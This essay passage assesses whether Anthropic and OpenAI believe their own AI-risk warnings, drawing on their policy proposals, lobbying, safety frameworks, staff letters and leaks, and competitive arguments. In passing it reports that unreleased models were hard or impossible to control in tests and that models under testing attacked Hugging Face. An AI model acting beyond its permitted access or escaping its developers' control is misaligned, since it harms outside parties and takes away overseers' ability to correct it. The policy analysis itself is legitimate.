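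OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's. In it, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that labs would agree on these limits and raise them only once safeguards were in place. Altman and Brockman's essay also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Parekh points out that they proposed no waiting period, government role or enforcement. A lab could agree to this proposal without giving anything up, so it is much weaker evidence than Amodei's plan that labs believe their warnings.

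The labs' record on legislation is mixed. In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that the government should license powerful AI models. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans for the most expensive models and let the state sue labs. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's author that it could drive talent out of California and that Congress should regulate the models' risks instead. Anthropic first asked legislators to let the state sue only after harm had occurred. After they weakened the bill, Anthropic wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill.

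A lab can believe in a danger and still think a particular bill is bad. Preferring federal law is also reasonable, although it was convenient for the labs when Congress showed little sign of passing any. Brockman's political spending is harder to reconcile with the essay he signed in November 2026. In 2025 he used his own money, not OpenAI's, to help fund Leading the Future, a political group that then set out to defeat Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act.

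OpenAI has since become more supportive of state laws. It announced its support for four Californian bills, on independent safety assessments, standards for AI auditors, the protection of young people, and safeguards against biological threats from AI. The last bill addresses the threat OpenAI warned about in June 2025. OpenAI's support for it could reflect belief in that warning or a response to political pressure in the autumn of 2026.

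### Safety pledges that can change

A safety framework should be one of the better tests of whether a lab believes its warnings, because the lab writes it before knowing how hard its promises will be to keep. Its value as a test depends on how easily the lab can get out of those promises. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) classifies each provision of OpenAI's April 2025 framework by whether it demands, requests, encourages or allows an action.

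Coggins and colleagues found that OpenAI's framework contained many requests but no demands, and concluded that it did not guarantee any measure to reduce risk. It prioritized testing in only three of 24 categories of AI risk. OpenAI's chief executive appoints the Safety Advisory Group and can decide without consulting it. The board can overrule the chief executive but is not required to.

Coggins and colleagues hold OpenAI's framework to a severe standard. They remark that it is "materially nothing more" than a PDF file, but hardly any voluntary policy could pass a test that treats this as a failing. They also relied on a May 2024 announcement to say that Altman helped lead the board's safety committee, though he left it that September. They studied only the framework's text, and OpenAI's later decisions to pause training and shelve a model went beyond anything they thought it guaranteed.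 California now also requires large labs to follow the frameworks they publish. Their main finding still holds despite these objections, because management's judgement, not the framework, protected the public in 2025.

OpenAI loosened its promises in that same revision. It stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk (Goldman and Kahn, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, 2025). It also said that it might "adjust" its requirements if another lab released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, which drew criticism (Fortune, 2025). Any such change has conditions, which critics who quote only that line leave out. OpenAI must confirm what the rival has done, publicly acknowledge the change, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions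 are sensible, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met most of them.

Anthropic made a similar retreat in early 2026, when the third version of its policy dropped the earlier commitment to stop if its safeguards fell behind its models. A lab that never believed its warnings would abandon such a promise as soon as it became burdensome, but a lab that believed them might also do so if it thought its own pause would achieve nothing while others carried on. The retreat does show that neither belief nor a published promise was enough to make Anthropic accept an open-ended risk of stopping alone.

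### What staff say for themselves

Employees who speak without their company's permission are useful witnesses because they know the models and have less reason to promote them. If labs had invented the danger for publicity, their own researchers would be the most likely to know, and would be unlikely to worry about it or resign over it.

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In June, Anthropic and OpenAI had both backed the idea of a coordinated slowdown, so signers from those labs were not contradicting their employers. The letter also did not ask the labs to stop anything. Six weeks later, Amodei used the letter's title for his own essay, which linked to the letter. His staff may have influenced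 him, or they may have agreed with a position the company already held.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, gave up more when he resigned from Anthropic in September over the safety of the technology, a few days before Amodei's essay appeared (Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026)). Employees who leave usually lose any shares they have not yet earned, and Anthropic was about two months from selling its shares to the public. His resignation is strong evidence that he believed in the danger, but it reflects less well on Anthropic, because he evidently did not think staying would help enough.

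The most detailed leak came on 24 November. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the labs could safely release their most powerful internal models, which had been difficult or impossible to control in some tests. Some wanted to keep the models internal, and others to stop training new ones. Several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and researchers feared executives would put profit first.

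OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. Anthropic is right about internal models. The models that attacked Hugging Face were being tested at the time, so a lab that cancels a release deals with only some of the danger.

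These accounts are limited as evidence. People who talk to reporters are not a random sample of staff, and Mills does not say how many employees "many" refers to. Some of the sources worked outside the two companies. Labs also attract people who already worry about AI. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of its responsible practices, so we would expect them to be concerned about the risks. Sceptics also regard phrases like "too powerful to release" as advertising, even when they come from an anonymous engineer.

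Still, the sources were describing products that their employers might be unable to sell, days after Anthropic's shares had begun trading. That is hard to see as part of a sales campaign. The testimony makes it very likely that many of the people behind the warnings mean them. It is much less informative about the executives who decide what to publish and when to launch, and what it does include about them mostly counts against them.

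### If one lab stops, who leads?

When accused of continuing to build what they warn about, labs usually answer that if a careful lab stopped, a less careful one would take the lead and the danger would be greater. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that a pause by a single lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. Amodei adds that a leading lab can pull others towards better practices, and that authoritarian states must not get there first.

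The argument is reasonable, but it depends on numbers that nobody has. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if a careful lab leads and 15% if its rival does. If the careful lab stays in the race, it has a 60% chance of leading, and the overall risk is 12%. If it drops out, the rival leads and the risk is 15%. But another competitor may also make everyone hurry. If the careful lab's presence adds more than three percentage points to the risk whoever leads, dropping out is safer. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but he doesn't say by how much.

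Every lab can also make the same argument about its rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI can each cite the other as a reason to keep going, but they cannot both be the more careful one. 罗 observes that the companies now calling for a slowdown are the ones in the lead, and a slowdown that applied to everyone would tend to keep them there.

Taken loosely, the reply could excuse almost anything. A lab could drop a test, shorten a delay or weaken a filter, and say each time that a worse company would otherwise pull ahead. Amodei names one limit: Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But he doesn't say what test result would persuade him, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the condition had been met.

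Taken strictly, the reply gives a lab a reason only to keep developing models, not to sell each one as soon as it can, because a lab can withhold a model from customers and continue its research. It needs revenue to pay for that research, which limits how much it can withhold. Anthropic kept Mythos-class models from the general public for about two months and OpenAI skipped a release entirely, yet neither obviously lost its place among the leaders. By Epoch AI's estimates, Mythos was about four months further ahead of the trend than GPT-5.5, a lead large enough to allow some delay.

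Competition also doesn't justify opposing a law that would bind American rivals equally. A lab that would be more careful if not for competition should welcome such a law, unless the law is badly designed or would mainly help foreign labs. Lobbying is therefore a better test of a lab's sincerity than its model releases, and it is the test on which Anthropic's recent record looks best and OpenAI's looks most uneven.

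Labs could also promise to slow down on condition that named rivals do the same. A lab that keeps going only because its competitors do would lose little by signing, since the promise would bind it only if they signed too. Altman discussed a coordinated pause with his staff in September, according to Siddiqui, and the heads of other large AI companies soon backed Amodei's call (Gibson 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). Amodei says that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need the government's support. Competition law does restrict agreements between rivals to hold back their products, but the labs could still publish the terms they would accept and ask the government for permission.
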